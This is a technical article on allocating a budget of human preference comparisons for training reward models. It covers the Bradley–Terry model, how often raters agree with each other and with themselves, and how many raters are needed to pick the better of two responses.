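# Allocating human preference comparisons for reward models

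## What does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks whose results a program can't easily check, such as writing a charming poem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons.

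The judgements cost money, and they are noisy because the raters who make them disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Someone who can pay for 20,000 judgements therefore has to decide which responses to show, how many raters should see each pair, and when to stop. Sensible choices depend on how a judgement turns into a score and what the scores are for.

### From a prompt to a training loss

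In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example from February 2025, when two language models were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One produced neat couplets, and the other produced a looser poem that plays on the fish's three-second memory. The two poems form a response pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt, shown side by side. A rater reads both and picks one, and that choice is a comparison. It adds one record to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

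The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. During training, it scores the chosen poem and the rejected poem separately. The training procedure subtracts the rejected poem's score from the chosen poem's and adjusts the network's weights to increase the difference.

Another rater might well have picked the other poem. The win probability, p, is the chance that a randomly drawn comparison favours the first response of the pair. The draw covers both who the rater is and how that rater happens to judge at that moment. If 70 in 100 such comparisons would favour the couplets, p is 0.7. The gap, written Δ, is the distance of p from one half:

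Δ = |p − 1/2|

Let p be the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second. The gap is the distance between p and 0.5, so it is 0.2 whether p is 0.7 or 0.3. When the gap is small, a single comparison gives almost no evidence about which response is better. At p = 0.52, 48 comparisons in 100 favor the worse response on average.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It makes the win probability depend only on the difference d between the two scores:

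P(A beats B) = σ(d), where d = r(A) − r(B) and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preference probabilities, so a score of 3 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the training loss from this formula by maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the observed choices were most probable. For one comparison the loss is

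loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Some values (with natural logarithms) give a feel for the scale.

| Score difference | Win probability of the higher-scored response | Gap | Loss if the rater picks it | Loss if the rater picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
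| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The lower the probability the reward model assigned to a rater's choice, the larger the training loss and the more the weights change. This is true whether the model was wrong or the rater was careless.

Suppose n raters judge the same pair and k of them pick A. Their losses add up to −k log σ(d) − (n − k) log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = k/n. If seven of ten raters pick A, the best score difference d is log(7/3), or about 0.85. With one rater, no finite difference minimizes the loss, because k/n is either 0 or 1 and the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Two things limit this in training. The same weights have to score every other response, and developers commonly make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, as Lambert notes.

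Sharing weights lets a reward model learn from few comparisons per response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. Estimating a separate score for each of N competitors from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Preference datasets typically hold only N/2 comparisons for N responses, since each response appears in one pair and one rater judges each pair. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, but a reward model predicts scores from features of the text, so a judgment about one goldfish poem also shifts the scores of other poems. A pair therefore does not need many raters to be useful for training, though this leaves open whether repeats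 (further comparisons of a pair that someone has already judged) are worth paying for.

Sun and colleagues also describe assumptions about raters that can underlie the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has one true utility. Each rater perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model. Under these assumptions, disagreement is random variation around a utility that all raters share. That seems reasonable when careless raters check a factual answer, but less so when they judge a poem, because some people like rhyme and others can't stand it.

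### What the scores can get right

At a minimum, a reward model should put responses in the right order. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order matters, and any transformation of the scores that preserves it would work equally well. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the Bradley–Terry model is not necessary, and that an ordinary classifier can replace it if it gets the order right. For a single pair, getting the order right means knowing whether p is above or below one half.

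However, a reward model can recover a ranking from human comparisons only if one exists. Take three responses, A, B and C, and suppose that A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A then beat C more than half the time. If A beats C in 55% of comparisons, the condition holds, and the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. If A beats C in only 45%, the preferences form a majority cycle, and no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, because whichever response is ranked first, a majority prefers another to it. The Bradley–Terry model makes a much stronger assumption than weak stochastic transitivity. Its score differences add, so the two 60% preferences imply that A beats C in 69% of comparisons. A rate of 55% therefore contradicts the model, even though the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority. A reward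 model gives each response a single number, so it produces a ranking in all of these cases, even when no ranking fits the majority preferences. Lambert warns that measured preferences may stop being transitive as the setting in which people express them grows more complex.

Strength of preference is harder to learn. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. To choose, the system needs to know how much people prefer each outcome to the next, as well as the order of the outcomes. Strength also helps predict preferences between pairs that nobody has judged. For example, if people strongly prefer A to C and only weakly prefer A to B, they presumably prefer B to C.

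The order of a reward model's scores is enough to pick the best of several finished responses, but when the scores are used for reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between them also matters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses an objective equal to the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Under this objective, doubling all score differences has the same effect as halving the penalty, and stretching them unevenly changes how often the trained model produces each kind of response.

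A single choice shows which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from the win probability, and this inference can be wrong. For example, nearly every rater will prefer a response without a typo to the same response with one, but only slightly. The model nonetheless assigns the pair a large score difference. Some interfaces have raters indicate how much better the chosen response is, but according to Lambert, most teams then reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected labels. Meta used such ratings for its Llama 2 language model, requiring a wider score margin for stronger preferences, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

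A win probability also depends on whose preferences are measured, and the raters may not be the people whose preferences matter. Suppose 80% of a company's contractors prefer the shorter of two answers, but only 45% of its users do. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same contractors would make the estimate of the 80% more precise but provide no information about the 45%. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and acknowledged that their procedure follows "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than human values at large. As a partial check, they divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the labellers had been through the same hiring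 process, so the result is only limited evidence of how well the models would predict the public's choices.

Learning a population's preferences accurately requires raters who resemble that population and records that keep minority votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the share of raters who prefer each response, which is called a soft label, rather than on the majority's choice alone.

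### What a budget can buy

The price of human comparisons varies considerably. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes, with a team of fewer than 20 people completing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. Lambert describes a commercial contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as a smaller one.

*AIR* (2025) divides a preference dataset into instructions, response pairs and annotations, and a developer can spend a budget on more of any of them. At $0.50 per comparison, $10,000 buys 20,000 comparisons. The developer could cover the widest range of requests by using 20,000 different prompts, with one pair per prompt and one rater per pair. Using 5,000 prompts with four different pairs each, still with one rater per pair, gives more information about how several responses to the same request compare.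 The developer could also have five raters judge each of 4,000 pairs. Only this last plan directly measures the win probability of a particular pair; under the other two, the developer relies on the reward model to infer it from similar pairs.

Raters can produce pairs with less effort by ranking a whole list. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, but these pairs are not independent evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for linear reward models, splitting a ranking into pairs still leads to the right scores in the long run, but with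 more variance than fitting the ranking as a whole. Pairs from a single ranking also cannot test whether a rater's preferences are transitive, because putting the responses in order forces the pairs to be consistent.

### How developers have collected comparisons

Christiano and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They trained three reward predictors side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed contractors the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call randomly chosen pairs plus a Bradley–Terry model the standard approach and trace it to this work. That may describe later practice, but the 2017 study used uniformly random pairs only as a control condition, though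 they did better than the disagreement method on some tasks.

In 2022, contractors for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses per prompt, mainly to speed up collection. The training set had 33,000 prompts. Using a single rater per pair has also been common. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* has one labeller for most comparisons, and the paper's experiments could use only the small subset with several.

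More recent public datasets differ in how they treat repeated ratings. In Lambert's judgement as of November 2026, the largest recent human preference datasets released for training models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest of these, which has 40,476 samples, each with two responses from different language models. Three to five independent raters score each sample from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team keeps the three ratings that agree best, discards the sample if even those lie more than two points apart, and rounds their average to a whole number. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove minority views. If five raters answer −2, −2, −2, 2 and 3, the final label is −2, which doesn't show that two of the five preferred the second response.

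Smaller collections from 2026 vary in whether they use more than one rater. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies whether AI agents leak sensitive information, has two to six raters per training prompt, with a median of two. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, each judged only by the user who wrote the prompt. A second rater would add little there, because the vote records whether that user liked the website, which only the user can judge.

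## How often do raters disagree with one another and with themselves?

Researchers usually report disagreement as an agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters of the same pair choose the same response. The agreement rate depends on the win probability. Two raters drawn independently both choose the first response with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)², so

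P(two raters agree) = p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2Δ²

If two raters each independently prefer the same response with probability 0.7, they agree 58% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% implies a win probability of 0.84 for the preferred response if every pair has the same gap, and a handful of raters would then usually find the majority's choice on any pair. But real pairs vary, and the same 73% could come from a dataset in which raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. One rater would be enough for the unanimous pairs, while no number of raters would find a winner on the rest. The number of raters a developer needs therefore depends on the spread of win probabilities as well as the average, and measuring the spread requires several ratings of the same pair.

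### The early datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a language model on comparisons of summaries. Its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. The researchers agreed less often on harder pairs. Their rate was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model and about 80% when they compared a human-written summary with one from a weaker model. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that discussion helped them notice things they had missed, though some may also have deferred to their colleagues.

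For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group, who had not taken the screening test. Most of the training comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, which the team attributed to cost.

The figure most often quoted for Anthropic's early data is lower, at about 63%. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which compares crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers and gives no rate for agreement among crowdworkers. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose one of two replies to continue with at each turn, so each pair was rated only by the person who wrote the prompt. The team let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and it dropped every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest available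 preference, which removed many close comparisons.

### Datasets with several raters per pair

Two more recent datasets, MultiPref (four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (three to five for each of about 12,000), give a better view of how much raters differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual ratings, which the original releases had merged into one label per pair. It counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, and left out pairs on which everyone had answered with a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

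Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure of agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5 and the researchers inferred the preference from the difference in scores.

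A third statistic, the average share of raters on the majority side, is easy to mistake for a direct estimate of the win probability. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* reports a share of 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries with 7.56 raters per pair. But small groups produce majorities by chance. Three raters tossing fair coins would give an average majority share of 75%, four would give 69%, and seven 66%. HelpSteer2's 74% is thus close to what coin tosses would produce, and MultiPref's 63% is below it. The raters weren't necessarily guessing, since both datasets allow ties, which probably lower the shares, but we can learn little about p from a majority share based on three or four raters. The 84% for the Reddit summaries is well above the chance level and is good evidence that raters often agreed.

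In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent ratings for each pair of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Disagreement was high on average, and the split of votes varied widely from pair to pair. Even with 25 ratings, an estimated win probability near one half has a standard error of 0.1, so a 15 to 10 vote is compatible with raters overall being evenly split.

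### High agreement after filtering

Reported agreement is much higher in NVIDIA's more recent preference datasets, mostly because the team filters the ratings after collecting them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters compare each pair of responses on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The raw ratings had a kappa of 0.489. A filter that keeps the three closest ratings for each pair, which the team later reused for HelpSteer3-Preference, removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs whose average rating rounded to zero (22% of the samples) raised it to 0.878.

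Choosing the three closest of five ratings would increase agreement even if all five were random, so the raw 0.489 is the figure to use when planning how many raters to hire. The same caution applies to the 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference.

Preference strength also varied with who managed the raters. In the three parts of HelpSteer3-Preference that Scale AI handled, ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual part, handled by the company Translated, they cluster around zero. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper suggests that one vendor may have trained its raters, openly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Either way, a developer can't assume that a "slight" preference means the same thing in two datasets.

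### Experts and crowdworkers

Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison in MultiPref, so the dataset can show whether the choice of raters matters. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two pools on all 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of them. A pool of two that splits has no majority, so its label depends on an arbitrary rule. Jha's main analysis therefore uses the 2,885 pairs on which the raters within each pool agreed. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these (counting a tie as a label) and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the subset leaves out the harder pairs. Recording a tie whenever a pool splits lowers the figure to 2.5%, because the same 265 or so reversals are divided by all 10,461 pairs.

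These reversals are weaker evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers than they seem. If both groups had the same preferences, with no ties and a win probability of 0.82 on every pair, two raters from each group would still choose opposite winners by chance on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. To show that the groups differ, a study would need to compare the expert–crowd reversal rate with the rate between two sets of crowdworkers, which requires at least four crowdworkers per pair.

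Experts and crowdworkers disagreed on single pairs but ranked MultiPref's six language models in the same order. A model's win rate averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in one direction largely cancel those in the other. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, shows similar stability. When its team split the ratings into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half, the reliability was 0.975 for labeled ads and 0.966 for unlabeled ones.

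Jha warns that the identical rankings are not very reassuring, because they depend on how far apart the models were. Changing the pool typically moved each model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, so the difference between two models moved by about 2.6 points. The closest two models on the leaderboard were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the distance between neighbours would shrink from 4.0 to 2.2 points, and the chance that at least one changes rank would rise to 86%. With twenty models, a change would be nearly certain. The calculation assumes that the shifts are normally distributed and independent across models, which is hard to test with only six models.

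Jha expects disagreement between the two rater pools to affect reward models more than leaderboards, because reward models train on labels for individual pairs. However, Jha tested only language models used as judges. The effect on a reward model could be smaller than the disagreement on single pairs suggests, since its shared weights average over similar pairs. It would be largest where the two pools differ consistently, for example if experts always penalised a kind of error that crowdworkers overlook.

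### Asking the same person twice

Raters also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own past queries. One response in each pair used the participant's stored memories and the other did not. Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

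| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have known what they wanted better than a hired rater would. Some of the changes may be moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals run from roughly 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones. Both would be wider if they accounted for all the judgements coming from only ten people. Strong preferences may plausibly be more stable, but this study alone can't establish that. The team nevertheless tested its reward models only on strong preferences because it considered the slight ones too inconsistent.

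Larger sources of repeated judgements use scores instead of choices between two responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for cases where one person scored identical or very similar content more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by at least that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%). One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points.

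A rater's scores can change while their preferences stay the same. For example, a rater in a generous mood may score both responses 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. Many of the PluriHarms cases also involve differently worded prompts, some of which really did differ in harmfulness. When Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at prompts with equivalent content, they found differences of more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

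*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated 24 judgements after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Raters gave the same rating in 16 cases for overall similarity and in 19 for similarity of meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar two responses were, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that self-consistency can't be measured from the more widely used preference datasets, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

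### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined diverging pairs to find out what the raters might be disagreeing about. They developed ten categories of possible causes from 100 examples in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each to check that they applied the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

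| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
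| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that raters miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement over length, raters compared one model's 356-word answer with another's 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. A typical ambiguous prompt asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's virtues, and the other showed a command line ready for input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error.

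The table only partly supports that conclusion. It shows that raters usually disagreed about responses that differed in style, but many pairs on which raters agree also differ in style, and the table doesn't include those. Reading a pair also doesn't reveal whether the rater who chose the long answer about necklaces would choose it again next week.

Some disagreement comes from the question developers ask. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge responses either by overall preference or by helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With a single question, each rater has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people evidently weigh them differently. Separate questions increase agreement, but someone still has to choose the weighting before a reward model can give each response one score.

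### Inattention, near-ties and lasting differences

Suppose that raters choose response A over response B in 80% of comparisons. This could happen for at least three reasons. Perhaps every rater prefers A, but 40% of the choices are careless clicks, half of which select B. Perhaps every rater finds the choice close and picks A 80% of the time. Or perhaps 80% of raters reliably prefer A and the other 20% reliably prefer B.

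| Reason for the 80% | Two raters agree | A rater repeats the same choice | Choices on an obvious pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 68% | 68% | 20% still wrong |
| Near-tie | 68% | 68% | Almost all correct |
| Lasting difference | 68% | 100% | Almost all correct |

A dataset with one rating per pair can't show whether people disagree. A second rater can reveal disagreement, but the disagreement rate alone can't show whether the cause is lasting differences between raters, near-ties or inattention. Asking the same rater again separates lasting differences from the other two causes, and pairs with an obvious answer separate inattention from near-ties. Real data mix all three. If particular raters are careless, their ratings on other pairs would reveal it, but only if the developer records who gave each rating. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that without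 rater identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same vote shares.

There is some evidence for each explanation. When raters may declare a tie, much of their disagreement seems to come from near-ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between calling a tie and picking a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same answer 44% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. When the interface forces a choice, as it did for HelpSteer2-Preference, near-ties show up as apparent conflicts. Its designers wanted raters to look harder for small differences, and this worked to some extent. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a consistent winner in the direct comparison.

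Inattention is probably a smaller part of the problem in screened groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. They suggest that people often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM participant scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. Such a rater would look like someone choosing between two nearly equal answers, even if each judgement felt firm at the time.

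The evidence for lasting differences between raters is mostly indirect. Such differences would be consistent with the disputes over length and refusals that Zhang and colleagues describe, but confirming them would require measuring how often raters agree with each other and with themselves on the same pairs. The 68% self-agreement in the memory study and the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's raters can't be used for this comparison because the tasks, scales and people were different.

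What a developer should buy depends on why raters disagree. More raters average out careless clicks, though screening may reduce them more cheaply. Extra raters add little when two responses are nearly tied, since people have little preference between them. When people's preferences differ lastingly, more raters give a more precise estimate of the minority's size but don't reduce it, and a developer may then prefer a reward model that represents the disagreement. Repeating a subset of items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, can help distinguish these cases. At $0.50 per comparison, 400 repeats by the original raters would cost $200 of a $10,000 budget. If the repeats were spread over many raters and pairs, the developer could estimate the rate of self-agreement to within about five percentage points.

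## How many raters does it take to find the better of two responses?

To find the better of two responses, a developer can fix the number of raters in advance, ask each rater once, and keep the response with more votes. The better response is the one that most of the rater population would choose, so the vote is wrong when the panel's majority differs from the population's. The number of raters needed depends on the gap and on the error tolerance, δ, the highest probability of a wrong answer that the developer will accept. Let p > 1/2 be the win probability of the better response.

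### The error of a majority vote

If raters choose independently, the number of votes for the worse response follows a binomial distribution. With an odd number of raters n, the majority is wrong when at least (n + 1)/2 of them choose the worse response:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) (1 − p)^k p^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. With three raters the sum has two terms, one for two votes for the worse response and one for three:

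P(majority wrong) = 3(1 − p)²p + (1 − p)³

If each rater independently picks the better response with probability p, the majority of three raters picks the worse one 16% of the time at p = 0.75, compared with 25% for a single rater. At p = 0.60 the error rate is 35%, compared with 40%, so two extra raters help very little on a close pair.

Using three raters is nonetheless common. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using AI agents, three annotators independently label each recording of an agent's work, and more experienced reviewers look at the disagreements. A unanimous panel of three is better evidence than a two-to-one vote. At p = 0.75, a unanimous panel is wrong 3.6% of the time, but three raters would be unanimous on only 44% of pairs. At p = 0.60, even a unanimous panel is wrong 23% of the time.

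Adding a fourth rater doesn't reduce the error if the developer breaks ties with a coin toss. Any even number of raters then has the same error as the odd number below it. Other ways of breaking ties can distort the results. In MultiPref, which used pools of two raters, Jha found that one tie-breaking rule would make experts and crowdworkers rank the language models differently, while the opposite rule would not.

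### Why halving the gap quadruples the cost

The binomial sum gives exact answers but doesn't make it easy to see how the cost grows. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a simpler formula. The majority can be wrong only if the share of votes for the better response falls at least Δ below its expected value p. For n independent votes, the probability of this is at most exp(−2nΔ²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for n gives a sufficient number of raters:

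n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, a study of image labelling, define the exact requirement as the smallest odd n for which the binomial error is within the tolerance. For a tolerance of 5%, the two calculations give:

| Win probability | Gap | Error with three raters | Raters needed, exact | Raters needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 3% | 3 | 10 |
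| 0.75 | 0.25 | 16% | 9 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 35% | 67 | 150 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 43% | 269 | 600 |

Hoeffding's formula gives more than twice the exact number because it must hold for every n and every p. The ratio falls at stricter tolerances, to about 1.4 for close pairs at δ = 0.1%. In both columns, halving the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of raters.

If each rater prefers the better response with probability p = 0.5 + Δ, that response leads by 2Δn votes on average among n raters, while chance typically moves the lead by about √n votes. At p = 0.55, 100 raters produce an average lead of 10 votes, and chance moves it by about 10 as well. With 400 raters, the average lead is 40 and the random variation is about 20. The lead grows faster than the variation, but their ratio grows only in proportion to √n, so when Δ halves, n has to quadruple to keep the ratio the same.

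At $0.50 per comparison, finding the better response in one pair costs about $135 when p = 0.55. When p = 0.52, it takes about 1,690 raters and costs $845. A developer rarely knows the gap beforehand, so a fixed panel has to be large enough to detect the smallest gap that matters. This wastes comparisons on easy pairs unless collection can stop early.

Planning from an average win probability is risky for the same reason. If half of a dataset's pairs have p = 0.95 and the other half have p = 0.55, the average is 0.75. Nine raters per pair would give an error of 5% if every pair had p = 0.75, but the overall error for this dataset would be 19%, almost all of it on the close pairs.

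### Could a cleverer method need fewer comparisons?

If the developer fixes the number of comparisons in advance and has no prior reason to favour either response, no method beats a majority vote. The order of the votes contains no information about p, so only the count matters. The 269 raters in the table are therefore the minimum for any method with a fixed panel.

The minimum depends on how much one vote should change the developer's mind. If the developer knows that the gap is 0.05 but not which response is better, a vote for response A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. Each vote is weak evidence, and most votes cancel out. In a typical hundred, the 45 votes for the worse response cancel 45 of the 55 for the better one. For a gap of Δ, one vote moves the logarithm of the odds by about 4Δ, and the net movement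 is a fraction 2Δ of the total, so the average gain per comparison is about 8Δ². At a gap of 0.05, reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes 147 comparisons on average. A panel of fixed size needs more because it has to allow for unlucky draws.

*Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* contains a general theorem of this kind. Any test that uses n independent observations to decide between two hypotheses has, under at least one of them, an error probability of ¼ exp(−nK) or more. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence per observation and here is about 8Δ². Any method therefore needs at least about

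n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (8Δ²)

comparisons. At p = 0.55 and δ = 5% this gives 81, well below the true minimum of 269, but it shows that the requirement grows with 1/Δ² for every method. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves the same for telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one with 99% reliability. Choosing when to stop doesn't avoid the problem either. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, prove that a procedure that doesn't know the gap still needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons on average, plus a small extra cost for not knowing it.

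Widening the gap is consequently worth more than adding raters. If clearer instructions or more careful reading raised p from 0.55 to 0.60, the developer would need 67 raters instead of 269. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by assuming that the log-odds of choosing one response over the other are

log-odds = η + βD

where D is the difference in value a rater would see after full consideration, β is how much attention the rater pays, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers. Two pairs may both have p = 0.55, one because the responses are almost equally good and the other because one response contains a serious error that few raters notice. Xing calls these "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The votes look the same, but in the second case a wrong answer matters much more, and doubling the attention would cut the number of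 raters to about a quarter. If nobody pays attention to the difference, no number of raters is enough. Xing's model doesn't specify how much a developer would have to pay for that extra attention.

Liao and colleagues raised the quality of the average vote differently. They trained a model to predict which planned image labels would disagree with the majority, and cancelled those assignments before anyone did them. In simulations on two datasets, this removed over 35% of the repeat labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. But most of their images had a right answer. With preferences, the same policy would cancel the votes of people likely to dissent, and the remaining raters might no longer represent the population.

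### Getting several pairs right at once

A tolerance of 5% applies to one pair. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, and if each pair has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is far higher. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, which is 30% for the six pairs. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 26%, but the same raters often judge all six pairs, and the union bound holds even when errors aren't independent.

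To keep the total error within 5%, the developer can allow each pair an error of 5%/6, or 0.83%. If the better response in every pair has a win probability of at least 0.75, the exact calculation gives 21 raters per pair instead of nine, or 126 comparisons instead of 54. At $0.50 per comparison, one prompt costs $63, and a budget of $10,000 covers 158 prompts.

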